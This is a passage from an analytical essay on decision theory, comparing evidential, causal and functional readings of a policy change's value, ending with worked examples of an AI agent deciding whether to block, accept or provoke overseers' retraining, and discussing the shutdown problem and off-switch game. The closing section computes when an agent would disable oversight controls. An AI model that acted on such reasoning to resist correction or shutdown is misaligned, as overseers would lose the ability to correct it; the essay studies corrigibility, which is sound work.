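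The argument fails for conditioning because conditioning keeps a further factor for every later act, μ(a_i | s, h_i), which is the probability that an agent in state s would act that way. With these factors, the sums equal the probability that the agent will go on to follow π, rather than 1, and that probability can differ between hidden states. This is why the policy-evidential agent's plan to refuse a kitten was evidence of its health in the sequential kitten problem. An intervention deletes these factors, so a causal agent does not treat its own plans as evidence of its health. If it skips the doctor, its best plan is to pet any kitten it meets, which is worth −4.4, so it accepts a loss of 4 to see the doctor instead.

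The proof covers only the next observation. This matters for longer plans because the act becomes part of the history after the first step, and the weight μ(s | h, a, e) is then conditioned on it as evidence. Suppose the illness in the original kitten problem appears one step after the petting, with no decision in between. By the second step, an agent that has petted the kitten assigns infection a probability of 0.8. The recursive formula therefore values petting at 1 − 8 = −7 and refraining at −2, which are the evidential values. An intervention on the whole policy leaves the probability of infection at 0.5 throughout and gives −4 and −5, the same values as when the illness was immediate.

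A short delay should not reverse a causal agent's choice. To value a change of the whole policy, one has to keep the intervention in force at every step:

V_do^π(h) = Σ_s μ(s | h) · E[ total utility after h | s, π ]

On the causal reading, the expectation is over the observations that would follow if the hidden state were s and the agent acted as π prescribes. The agent's acts never change the weights on s.

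### Is a policy change an intervention?

The do-operator represents an intervention, which Stern's *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice* describes as an exogenous cause that fixes an act. Because an intervention comes from outside the causal model, it is normally no evidence about anything that the act does not influence. An outsider who rewrites an agent's policy overrides the policy that the agent's history would have produced, but overriding alone does not make the rewrite an intervention in this sense.

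Retraining a program after a run of accidents sets its policy, but the change is not exogenous. It removes the arrow from the program's own history to its policy and adds one from the roads, through the operators' decision, to the policy. Similarly, doctors who reserve a drug for their sickest patients determine who takes it, but taking it is still a sign that a patient is very ill. Experimenters assign treatments at random to remove arrows like the one from illness to treatment.

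In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek argue that much of the dispute between causal and evidential theorists comes down to whether one conditions on an event E or on an event I, which is an action to bring E about. If the action I shares no causes with the hidden state s, then P(s | I) = P(s), and an agent that conditions on I makes the causal theorist's choices. Huber, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, likewise treats the probabilities that follow an intervention as conditional probabilities of a certain kind. Causal and evidential theorists could then share one rule and disagree only about whether an agent intervenes when it decides. Applied to the depot, this approach would give retraining by lot its causal value and retraining after accidents its evidential value.

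According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Joyce holds that a deliberating agent that regards itself as free need not match its beliefs about its own acts to the earlier evidence about them. Such an agent has some reason to treat its decision as a new cause. But when operators impose a change, the agent is not deliberating about whether to make it, so Joyce's principle gives it no reason to ignore why they imposed it.

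Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, doubts that interventions can support the causal theory even for ordinary choices, because sometimes no intervention is possible. The causes of a choice may fully determine it, and a predictor may err only because it has imperfect access to those causes. No exogenous cause is then left to intervene, but the agent still has to decide. Schwarz points out that robots face decisions too, though hardly anyone thinks they have a freedom that escapes prior causes.

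In other cases an exogenous cause exists but has nothing to do with the agent's decision. For example, random electrical fluctuations in someone's muscles could make them take one box. This would be an intervention in the technical sense, but it would be odd to judge the choice by the effects of a muscle spasm.

Conditioning on an intervention can also provide evidence about the chances in the agent's world. Suppose an agent gives equal probability to two hypotheses about these chances. On the first, the chance that it intervenes and the chance of a good outcome are both 0.9, and on the second they are both 0.1. The two events are independent on each hypothesis. But intervening is evidence for the first hypothesis and raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.9. The probability of the good outcome therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, although the intervention has no effect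 on the outcome.

Schwarz's remedy is to return to Lewis and Skyrms. If the agent weights the causal hypotheses by P(K), which is the same for every act, it no longer matters whether its act is evidence for one of the hypotheses. He thinks this makes the notion of an intervention redundant.

The best reply to the worry about policy changes is that the causal value of a policy does not require the change to be a real intervention. The agent only needs to be able to say which facts the change would leave unchanged. We can read do(π) as a supposition made for comparison, which implies nothing about how the new policy would actually come about. Even if the route planner has learned that its operators retrain it because of accidents, it can still estimate what cautious planning would add on good roads and on bad ones. The evidential value better forecasts how many parcels will arrive on time once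 the planner has learned of the retraining, while the causal value better measures what the retraining contributes.

The supposition needs care when the agent already has evidence about the results of the change. Hitchcock (2015), in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, extends the interventionist approach to such "exotic" cases, which include crystal balls and time travel. Stern finds that the approach can still go wrong in these cases. In one example, a burglar will pick one of 1,000 houses at random and break down its door if necessary. A reliable crystal ball shows the agent that its door will be down in the morning. The agent could kick the door down itself, which would hurt a little. Given what the ball shows, burglary is quite likely, but if the agent also kicks the door, the probability falls back to 1 in 1,000. Even an exogenous kick is then evidence against a burglary, because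 the kick and the burglar are rival explanations of the broken door.

A program with a reliable forecast that its vans will drive slowly is in the same position. Either bad roads or cautious planning would explain the slow driving, so even if the program were chosen by lot to be retrained to plan cautiously, the retraining would make bad roads less likely given the forecast. Stern proposes that the agent should condition on an intervention that brings the forecast event about, rather than on the event itself. In the burglar example, the door might be knocked down by something unconnected with either the agent or the burglar. Kicking the door is then no evidence about the burglar, so a causal agent doesn't kick it.

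### What goes into the hidden state

If the causal reading relies on a list of facts that the change does not affect, its verdicts depend on which facts are listed. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with Newcomb's problem. One can divide the possibilities by whether the predictor's guess is right, instead of by what the predictor guessed. Holding the probability of a right guess fixed at 0.99 then gives one-boxing a value of $990,000 and two-boxing a value of $11,000, which are the evidential values. This is a mistake because, given what the predictor has guessed, the agent's choice determines whether the guess is right.

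The same thing can happen with no visible mistake when a modeller merges all the hidden states into one, as Everitt, Leike and Hutter do. In the one-step kitten problem, the merged model drops infection as a separate state and keeps only the probability of illness, which is 0.8 after petting and 0.2 after refraining. With just one hidden state, the act cannot be evidence about which state the agent is in, so intervening and conditioning give the same result. Petting now has a causal value of −7 and refraining −2, so the agent refrains. In the original model the values were −4 and −5, and the agent chose to pet the kitten.

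A causal theorist will reply that the second model is false because it represents petting as a cause of illness. On Lewis's account, the modeller cannot freely choose between the two models, since a dependency hypothesis must include every causal fact that bears on what the agent cares about. Joyce and others have given formulas that yield the same result however the possibilities are divided. But these formulas use causal suppositions, so anyone who applies them must already assume the causal facts on which the two models differ.

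With the reply, we can tell which model is right when the facts are known, but not how an agent could discover those facts. An agent that learned its model only by recording acts and observations could not distinguish the two kitten models, because they assign the same probability to every record. It would need some other source of causal knowledge, such as a trial that randomly assigns who pets the kitten. Such trials are harder to obtain for whole policies. A program that its operators have retrained twice has only two cases to learn from, and neither was random, because the operators had reasons for both.

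### Bets on a determined past

Some recent objections need no predictor at all, only an agent that believes the past and the laws of nature determine everything it does. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, discusses a bet devised by Ahmed. Let P be the proposition that the past and the laws together determine that the agent will not raise its arm. The payoffs are:

| | P is true | P is false |
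|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Don't raise it | $1 | −$10 |

The agent is certain of determinism. If it raises its arm, P must be false and it loses $1, and if it does not, P must be true and it wins $1. But the agent cannot affect the past or the laws, so a causal agent holds the probability of P fixed at p. Raising the arm is then worth 11p − 1 and not raising it 11p − 10. The causal agent therefore raises its arm and loses $1, even though it could have foreseen the loss.

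Adam Elga has turned a related example into a proof, which Fusco sets out and answers. An agent is confident of a set of deterministic laws D. In the first problem, it can raise its hand to bet that D is true or keep its hand down to bet that D is false, at equal stakes. In the second, it gets a large prize if the past was such that, under D, it would raise its hand (call this H). It also gets a small bonus for keeping its hand down. A causal theorist wants to bet on D in the first problem and, as in Newcomb's problem, to take the bonus in the second, however small.

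Write P_up and P_down for the agent's probabilities on the supposition that its hand goes up or stays down. Betting on D requires P_up(D) > P_down(not D). Taking even the smallest bonus requires P_up(H) ≤ P_down(H). If D is true and the hand goes up, H must be true, and if H is true and the hand stays down, D must be false. Elga assumes that these connections still hold when the agent supposes an act, and it follows that

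P_up(D) ≤ P_up(H) ≤ P_down(H) ≤ P_down(not D)

This contradicts the condition for betting on D, so no way of supposing acts can deliver both choices.

Fusco replies that the proof assumes the agent brings the same beliefs to both problems. She appeals to a story in which a traveller must choose between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death's appointment book almost certainly names the city where he will go. As he leans towards Aleppo, he grows more confident that the book names Aleppo, and Damascus starts to look safer. The stakes change how likely he thinks he is to perform each act, and so change his beliefs about facts correlated with those acts. Elga's two problems offer different prizes, so the agent may have different beliefs in each by the time it acts, and the inequalities no longer combine into a contradiction. A drawback of this reply is that an agent's beliefs about the world then depend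 partly on what it stands to win.

Fusco's reply removes the contradiction in Elga's proof, but it does not help with Ahmed's bet. Raising the arm in that bet is $9 better for every value of p, so no shift of belief during deliberation can change the causal agent's choice. Kment considers a different reply, on which the past would have been slightly different if the agent had acted otherwise. This gives the right answer in Ahmed's bet but fails in a slightly altered version of it.

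Kment concludes that the causal theory needs amending. He proposes that an agent use the evidential rule on the assumption that its act is determined by facts its decision does not affect, and the causal rule on the opposite assumption. The agent then averages the two results, weighting each by how likely it thinks the corresponding assumption is. A program that is certain its code and inputs determine everything it does would therefore give the causal rule no weight.

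## The logical reading of a policy's value

An agent that takes the logical reading supposes that the computation behind its choice gives a different result, and that everything else that runs or predicts that computation changes to match. Suppose each of the forty-one depots with identical route planners delivers 80% of its parcels on time when all of them plan ordinary routes. If only one depot plans cautiously, it sits in the same traffic jams, leaves longer gaps between its vans and delivers 78%. If all forty-one plan cautiously, the jams ease and each delivers 86%. Cautious planning has a causal value of 78, because an intervention on one program's policy leaves the other forty unchanged, and a logical value of 86, because all forty-one change together. The present policy is worth 80 on both readings, so the program should welcome cautious planning on the logical reading but not on the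 causal one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed the idea in 2010 as timeless decision theory, and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn reached it independently. Yudkowsky and Soares developed it into functional decision theory, which Levinstein and Soares also defend in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. An agent following this theory treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would be best. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and its predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work properly and someone enters 6288 + 1048 on each, both display 7336, although neither display influences the other. It would be odd to imagine one displaying 3159 while the sum and the other calculator's display stayed the same.

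They call this relation subjunctive dependence, and it covers only some correlations. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo. Likewise, a lesion does not compute the agent's decision, so an agent that follows functional decision theory smokes in the lesion puzzle, even though it takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

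### Which node the agent sets

The causal and functional theories have nearly the same formula. Let P be the agent's beliefs, G its graph of what depends on what, x its observation and V its utility. "Argmax" picks the act a with the highest expected value:

CDT(P, G, x) = argmax_a E( V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x )

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax_a E( V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a) )

A causal agent sets ACT, the physical act. A functional agent sets a variable in its own model that stands for the output of its decision function on the inputs P, G and x. The function refers to itself, which is harmless because the agent needs only a name for the output, not its value.

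The formulas also differ in that a causal agent conditions on the observation x, while a functional agent uses x only to pick which variable to set. The functional agent can therefore suppose that it would have observed something else had its function behaved differently. In this respect the theory is updateless. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which the agent sets its whole policy instead of a single output, and valuing a policy change requires that version.

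MacDermott and colleagues show all three readings on one diagram. They give each variable an extra node, its mechanism, which fixes how the variable responds to its causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's policy. In Newcomb's problem the predictor responds to the policy, so the graph, with the mechanism of utility left out, is:

```
policy  ------>  prediction rule  ------>  prediction
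   |                                           |
   v                                           v
decision  ----------------------------->   utility
```

- An evidential agent conditions on the decision, E[U | D = d]. Its decision is evidence about its policy, and so about the prediction.
- A causal agent sets the decision, E[U | do(D = d)]. This cuts the arrow from the policy, so the decision carries no news about the prediction.
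- A functional agent sets the policy, E[U | do(policy = π)]. The effects run down both paths, through the decision and through the prediction.

MacDermott and colleagues separate two differences between the functional agent and the causal one. The functional agent sets its policy instead of its decision, and it uses a graph with logical as well as physical connections. In Newcomb's problem only the first difference matters, because a causal agent that sets its policy before the prediction also favours one box. A question about a policy's value already concerns the policy node, so the causal and logical readings of that value differ only in how they treat other copies of the same computation.

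### Twins

The twin prisoner's dilemma isolates this difference. An agent and its psychological twin sit in separate rooms, know that they reason in the same way, and each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Yudkowsky and Soares give these payoffs to the agent:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A causal agent treats the probability p that its twin cooperates as fixed, so cooperating is worth $1,000,000p and defecting is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000. It defects, its twin does the same, and each gets $1,000. A functional agent compares the outcomes of the function it shares with its twin returning "cooperate" or "defect". It cooperates because the first gives $1,000,000 and the second gives $1,000. An evidential agent also cooperates, because its own cooperation is proof of its twin's.

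Ranking policies does not help the causal agent this time, because a physical intervention on its own policy leaves the twin's alone.

With the payoffs above, cooperating has a higher logical value than defecting as long as the opponent's choice matches the agent's more than 50.05% of the time. Soares and Fallenstein consider an opponent that copies the agent's choice 80% of the time and otherwise does the opposite. Against this opponent, cooperating has a logical value of $800,000 and defecting $201,000.

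Yudkowsky and Soares use the story of Death's appointment book to argue that it is generally a mistake to hold a good prediction fixed. Death perfectly predicts which city the agent will be in. Survival is worth $1,000,000, and fleeing from Damascus to Aleppo costs $1,000. A functional agent expects to die in either city, so it stays in Damascus and saves the $1,000. Suppose the agent can also buy, for $1, a truly random coin that Death cannot predict. Tossing it to choose a city would give the agent a real 50% chance of survival. A causal agent turns the coin down because it treats Death's whereabouts as independent of its choice, and so already acts as if it had at least a 50% chance. Schwarz replies in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) that most causal theorists do not accept that their theory gets such cases wrong. But the agent knows it will die without the coin, so it is hard to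 see what it gains by deciding as if it might survive.

### A letter about termites

The logical reading differs from the evidential one in XOR blackmail, a smaller version of the scandal problem that Soares and Fallenstein used against the evidential theory. There is a rumour that the agent's house has termites, which would cost $1,000,000. Following the same rule as before, an honest predictor sends a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if either there are no termites and the agent will pay, or there are termites and the agent will refuse.

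Suppose the rumour has a 1% chance of being true, and let q be the agent's probability of termites once it has read the letter. The values in dollars are:

| | Evidential | Causal | Logical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −1,000 | −1,000 − 1,000,000q | −10,990 |
| Refuse | −1,000,000 | −1,000,000q | −10,000 |

The evidential agent pays, because paying is proof that the house has no termites. The causal and functional agents both refuse. The causal agent supposes that if it had paid, the letter would still have come and the termites would still be there, which would mean that an infallible predictor had erred. The functional agent supposes that if it had paid, the letter would not have come, so it also counts the cases with no letter. An agent that would pay loses $1,000,000 in the 1% of cases with termites, when no letter comes, and $1,000 in the other 99%. An agent that would refuse loses only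 the $1,000,000 in the 1%.

As with the scandal, an agent that conditions on its policy and leaves the letter out of its evidence also refuses. MacDermott and colleagues think that conditioning on policies is probably an adequate substitute for functional decision theory, since the two seem to diverge only in contested puzzles such as the smoking lesion. But retraining after accidents has the same structure as the smoking lesion. In the retraining case, the cautious policy had an evidential value of 66 and a causal value of 81. The roads do not compute anything the program computes, so if no other depot runs a copy, the logical value is also 81.

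### Altering one copy and deciding differently

For an agent that others can modify, supposing that one copy of its program is altered is importantly different from supposing that the original function returns something else. Physically altering one copy does not change what the function returns, just as breaking one calculator does not change the sum of 6288 and 1048. Soares and Fallenstein accept that, in the twins' game, a programmer who can rewrite one player after the copying but before the game should make it defect, as the causal theory advises. The other player will still follow its own code, and defecting gains $1,000 whatever that player does. A programmer who writes the code before the copying should make it cooperate, because both players will then run that code.

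Neither programmer needs a logical supposition, because rewriting one player physically affects only that player, and writing the common code physically affects both. The logical reading gives a distinct answer when the shared computation itself makes the decision. Suppose each twin can reprogram itself after the copying. The function they share also decides whether they do so. On the logical reading, an agent that considers making itself defect must therefore suppose that its twin also makes itself defect.

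The same goes for the depots, where the same new policy could be introduced in three ways. If the operators of one depot retrain their program, the function still returns ordinary routes at the other forty, and the change is worth 78. If the manufacturer retrains the common code and sends it to every depot, the change is worth 86 by ordinary causation. If each of the forty-one programs must accept or refuse retraining, and the operators abide by its answer, accepting has a logical value of 86 and a causal value of 78.

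Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a variant of their theory that looks closer to a policy change. Its agent asks what would happen if it used a different decision function, rather than if its own function gave a different output. They find that this does not avoid the difficulty. In Newcomb's problem the predictor has modelled the old function, so replacing that function does not change the prediction. To restore the link between function and prediction, the agent would have to suppose that the old function behaves like the new one, which is the original supposition again. For an imposed change, however, the agent is often right to suppose that the link is broken, since a predictor who modelled the old code and has not heard of the replacement will go on predicting the old behaviour. But if an overseer simulates the agent before deciding whether to modify it, that decision does depend on the original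 function.

### What would follow if a computation gave another output?

A deterministic function has only one possible output for a given input. Supposing a different output means supposing something mathematically false, and there is no accepted theory of what follows from such a supposition. Yudkowsky and Soares first write their theory with an operator that revises an agent's beliefs to make a logical sentence true, then concede that nobody knows how to define that operator. The formula with the do-operator avoids the problem by taking the graph G as given, but G must already include everything that would change along with the function's output. Yudkowsky and Soares describe finding such graphs from observation and experiment as perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

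MacDermott and colleagues add that random trials can reveal causal values if predictors could not have foreseen the assignments. They say that nobody can yet describe an experiment that would reveal logical values, even in principle.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation must be contradictory. The comparison fits an agent that has not yet worked out what it will do, but it is less helpful for one that can prove what it will do and still has to compare the alternatives.

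Drawing the graph by hand is also difficult, because the twin may run the same algorithm in another programming language or in disguised form, or may only have a rough model of the agent. Soares and Fallenstein therefore try to avoid using a graph. They treat the agent and a computable environment as programs, A() and E(). Their procedure goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome o and policy π, it checks whether standard arithmetic proves "if A() = π, then E() = o", and it picks the first policy for which there is a proof. Such a proof would take account of every copy of A(), including disguised ones. The procedure is an ideal definition rather than a usable algorithm, because no program can always determine whether a proof exists.

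The procedure can also recommend the wrong policy. Suppose the policies High, Medium and Low lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1, and the agent is a trivial program that always returns Low. Arithmetic then proves that the agent does not choose Medium. Since anything follows from a false assumption, arithmetic also proves that if the agent chooses Medium, the outcome is 3, and the procedure may recommend Medium. This error can occur when an engineer applies the procedure to somebody else's program, but not when the procedure evaluates itself. If arithmetic proved that the procedure would not choose some policy, that policy would appear to lead to the best outcome, so the procedure would choose it, and arithmetic would have proved a falsehood.

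### The five-and-ten problem

A slightly different search for proofs can mislead an agent even about itself. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about, illustrates this with a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The agent cares only about money, and it knows its own source code and that of its small world, which pays out whatever the agent takes. It spends a long time looking for a proof that taking the $5 pays more than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. No such proof ought to exist. Let S be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if the agent takes the $10 it gets $0".

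1. Suppose S is provable. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of S is true. The second half is true as well, because in logic an "if … then" statement counts as true whenever its "if" part is false, and the agent does not take the $10.
3. So if S is provable, S is true. The agent can prove this much, because it knows its own source code.
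4. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 says that whenever a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. So there is a proof of S.
5. The agent finds it and takes the $5.

Each step is logically valid. The agent's mistake is to read "if I take the $10, I get $0" as information about what it would get by taking the $10, when the sentence is true only because the agent does not take it. Further thought does not reveal the mistake, and since the agent never takes the $10, experience does not either.

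One repair is to have the agent act on the shortest proof it finds. It will then take the $10 here, because the genuine proof is very short. But if someone rewrites the world's program so that it behaves identically but is harder to analyse, the genuine proof gets longer while the spurious one stays about the same length. Adding uncertainty is not enough, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces this problem can make the same mistake when reasoning about that case. Another repair is to make the agent try every act occasionally so that it learns what each one brings, but this needs many similar problems, and an agent may face a given policy change only once.

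*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) adds that an adversary could exploit the weakness by giving such an agent a proof about its own choice. As a remedy, it describes an agent that would do otherwise if it found a proof that it will take a given act. If the proof system is consistent, no such proof can exist. This protects the agent from spurious proofs but doesn't settle what the untaken act would have led to.

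Löb's theorem can also help agents. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) studies programs that read each other's source code before they play. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. When two FairBots meet, a proof that they cooperate would make them cooperate, so by Löb's theorem there is such a proof, and they do. FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, even though it would gain more by defecting. A refined version called PrudentBot defects in that case. In this limited setting, "what my opponent does depends on what I do" has an exact meaning.

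The usual formal theories of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when an agent can reason about its own reasoning, again because of Löb's theorem. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) offers two replacements that stay consistent. Logical values require a consistent logic of belief and also an account of what would follow if an output were different from what it actually is.

### Objections and replies

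Schwarz refereed *Functional Decision Theory* for a philosophy journal, and three of his objections concern impossible suppositions. When mathematicians suppose something false to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. By that standard, if the function had returned "take both boxes", the opaque box would have been empty, and it would also have contained a million dollars. His second objection is that if an agent stays certain of arithmetic but also accepts something that arithmetic refutes, its beliefs violate the laws of probability. The third is that if the function's output for one problem changes, it is unclear whether its outputs for other problems stay the same. If they don't, an agent could choose an act because a different act would be good in a different problem.

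Schwarz asks why the agent doesn't simply suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which might be false but isn't impossible. This suggestion suits the task of valuing policies, since having a policy is just being a certain kind of agent. But one would still have to say whether the twin is also that kind of agent under the supposition, and the causal and logical readings differ on this.

William MacAskill raised further objections in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), and Abram Demski, who works on these theories, answered them in the comments. On the laws of probability, Demski points to logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical claims that have not yet been proved or disproved. He grants that it has so far yielded only a kind of conditional probability, closer to the evidential reading than to the logical one. He also says the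 missing definition would seem damning if a rival theory could avoid the problem, but he thinks none can, because if physics is mathematics, supposing a different physical act also means supposing a mathematical falsehood.

The June 2026 essay *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* rejects this last move. It argues that a causal agent holds fixed which things depend causally on its act, but need not hold fixed the initial conditions of the universe. The agent therefore never has to imagine performing one act under initial conditions that determine another. This seems right about ordinary causal suppositions, so the logical reading has a burden that the causal one does not.

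Other objections concern what the theory recommends. In MacAskill's best-known case, the agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb, and taking it means burning to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor, wrong once in a trillion trillion times, put the bomb in Left because it predicted that the agent would take Right, and left a note saying so. The agent is alone in the universe and will never face a predictor again. A functional agent takes Left, because if its function had returned "Left" there would almost certainly have been no bomb. MacAskill thinks any acceptable theory must recommend the better option to an agent who knows exactly what each option will lead to. Schwarz makes the same objection about an agent who could escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 but refuses because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed.

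Demski replies that one should judge a choice by the probabilities that define the problem, before the agent sees the bomb. By that standard, a policy of taking Left leads to a death once in a trillion trillion cases, while taking Right costs $100 nearly every time. On this view, complaining about the bomb is like complaining about a good bet that happened to lose. The two sides disagree about which agents to compare, as they do in the dispute over riches. Schwarz accepts that purely selfish functional agents often do better on average across a population, but he would compare agents already in a given problem, and by that test causal agents generally do better.

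This disagreement is about what to do once the agent sees the bomb, and it has little bearing on the value of the policy. MacAskill himself favours a "global" causal theory, which judges acts and dispositions separately by their effects. Under this theory, defecting can be the right act even when it is right to be the sort of person who cooperates. A causal theorist who holds this view can therefore agree that taking Left is the better policy to have, if it is adopted before the prediction.

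Schwarz's example of procreation bears on the value of policies. A man knows that having children would make his life miserable. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended childlessness, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all, so he has children. A reader of Schwarz's blog objected that the story is incoherent, because the father's choice would depend on the grandfather's, and so on back to an ancestor whose existence nothing explains. Schwarz answered that he meant a version in which the father's choice is only probably the same, and that he sees no sense, even a statistical one, in which functional agents do better in that version. Under the logical supposition, even the man's own birth counts as a benefit of his policy, although no change to his policy could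 have affected it.

MacAskill also doubts that there are facts about which computations match. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign wherever ours would omit one, and omit it wherever ours would show one. It computes something different from ours if the sign means "negative" there, but the same thing in another notation if a missing sign means "negative". Nothing about the machine itself determines which reading is correct. A predictor may also run nothing like the agent's computation, and rely only on knowing that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. A functional agent would then seem to have no reason to take one box.

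Demski accepts that a functional agent might be right to take both boxes when the prediction is that crude. He also suggests that some of the people whose behaviour informed the prediction may share the agent's reasons, which would leave a weak logical link. He concedes that the calculators pose a serious challenge, but he thinks anyone who holds that minds are computations must also say which computations are running.

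The challenge is practical for modifiable agents. Forty-one identical programs clearly compute the same function, but once a few depots have patched theirs or retrained them slightly on local data, it is unclear whether cautious planning by one of them should be valued at 86, 78 or something in between.

Recent formal work has mostly proceeded without the missing definition. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, defines the evidential and causal theories with structural equations, which state how each variable results from its causes. He then scores a decision theory by a hypothetical intervention that makes a whole population follow it, as education or public policy might. This makes precise the claim that one theory "outperforms" another, which MacAskill found too vague when Yudkowsky and Soares made it. Under certain assumptions, the best-scoring theory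 is a new one that Sjölander calls personal decision theory, in which agents maximise a subjective model of their own counterfactual utility.

Meulemans and colleagues make formal progress on the case of the twins. They use information theory to measure how similar two agents are as computations. They also define a new kind of equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs about the universe, including beliefs about itself and about how its behaviour correlates with that of others. They prove that their agents come close to such an equilibrium as they interact, provided that each gives some initial probability to the truth. These agents can cooperate with a twin without supposing anything impossible, because they treat their own choices as evidence. But this also leaves them without a separate logical value to use when a choice is evidence about a hidden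 state that computes nothing, such as the condition of the roads.

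## When each reading makes an agent block, accept or seek a change

An invented example makes it possible to compare the readings when overseers may change an agent's policy for reasons the agent cannot see. Conditions are good or bad with equal probability. The agent cannot tell which, but the overseers have some idea. They change its policy with probability 0.1 if conditions are good and 0.9 if they are bad. The agent's current utility function gives these values:

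| | Good conditions | Bad conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 100 | 20 |
| New policy | 80 | 10 |

The new policy is worse in both conditions. This is common because, as Hudson (2025) points out in *Corrigibility Transformation*, most goals are better achieved if the agent keeps pursuing them. An agent that has only partly learned a goal may therefore have an incentive to avoid the rest of its training.

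### The change as an event and as an act

If the agent learns that the overseers have left its policy alone, its probability of good conditions rises to 0.9, and it expects 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 92. If it learns of a change, that probability falls to 0.1, and it expects 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 10 = 17, so the evidential values differ by 75. Setting the policy from outside leaves the probability at 0.5, so the old policy has a causal value of 60 and the new one 45, a difference of 15. If nothing else runs or models the agent's computation, the logical values are also 60 and 45.

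Most of the 75-point gap comes from what the change indicates about conditions. An agent that kept its old policy in conditions that were 90% likely to be bad would expect 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 20 = 28. So 64 of the 75 points come from the higher chance of bad conditions, and the change itself lowers the expected value by the other 11. That figure is 11 rather than 15 because the overseers mostly make the change in bad conditions, where the new policy is only 10 points worse.

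It does not follow that an evidential agent would pay up to 75 to prevent the change, because "the overseers leave my policy alone" is an event that depends on their decision, while "I block the change" is an act. Jeffrey thought there was no effective difference between preferring something as news and preferring it as an act, "for you make the news". Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, quotes this remark and rejects it even for acts. The remark does not apply here anyway, because the overseers make the news, and an agent that disables their controls does not thereby learn that they would have left its policy alone.

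Suppose the agent can block the change, do nothing, or make the change certain, and that its choice carries no information about conditions. Blocking is worth 60 and making the change certain is worth 45. Doing nothing is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 80 = 98 in good conditions and 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 10 = 11 in bad ones, or 54.5 on average. Every reading gives these values, so every agent blocks, but would give up at most 5.5 in value to do so. That is the 50% probability of a change multiplied by the average loss of 11 when one occurs. Yudkowsky and Soares state the general condition under which the three theories agree, which is that the act causes everything that correlates with it except the agent's own decision function.

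An agent that confused the event with the act would value blocking at 92 and give up as much as 37.5 for it. The same confusion can arise when applying a theorem from *The shutdown problem* (Thornley 2024) about agents that can prevent a shutdown button from being pressed, leave it alone, or press it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) sets out the theorem's conditions, which include transitive preferences and indifference to tampering with the button as such. Under these conditions, the agent reliably prevents the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed to what it expects with the button pressed, and reliably presses the button itself if it has the opposite preference.

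The reasoning behind the theorem is that a higher chance of a better prospect is better. This works if the two prospects stay the same while their probabilities change. But in the overseers' case, keeping the old policy is worth 92 when the overseers decide not to change it and 60 when the agent blocks them. Comparing 92 with 17 therefore doesn't determine the agent's choice.

### Overseers who know something useful

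Suppose the example's new policy is worth 30 in bad conditions instead of 10. The expected value is still lower given news of a change than given news of no change, at 35 against 92. The new policy is also still worth less than the old one when set from outside, at 55 against 60. But leaving the decision to the overseers is now worth 63.5, more than either blocking or provoking a change, because they mostly introduce the new policy where it helps. All three readings therefore make the agent accept the overseers' decision.

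*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) proves a more general result of this kind. A robot can take an action whose utility U it does not know, or first let a human decide whether to switch it off. Being switched off has utility 0. If the human chooses rationally, the robot never has an incentive to disable the switch, because letting the human decide gives it the average of max(U, 0), which cannot be lower than the average of U. This holds even if the robot is sure its action is good, but the robot does need to trust the human's choice.

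Thorstad raises a similar objection to Thornley's theorem. If a human asks the agent to shut down before it acts, the request is a credible signal that continuing may lead to catastrophe, so an agent that would otherwise have resisted may now want to shut down. The effect depends on exactly what the request is evidence of. Suppose the overseers announce a change that the agent can still block, and that, given the announcement, conditions are 90% likely to be bad. With the original utilities, blocking is worth 28 and accepting is worth 17, so the agent will give up as much as 11 in utility to block. Accepting would not improve conditions. It becomes the better choice only if the new policy is worth more than about 22.2 in bad conditions, where the old one is worth 20.

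So evidence that things are going badly is not enough. The request must be evidence that things will go worse under the old policy than under the new one. Thorstad's catastrophe meets this condition, since the agent's continued operation would bring it about. (An agent might also comply because it cares about human preferences for their own sake, as Thorstad suggests, but that is a matter of its utility function.)

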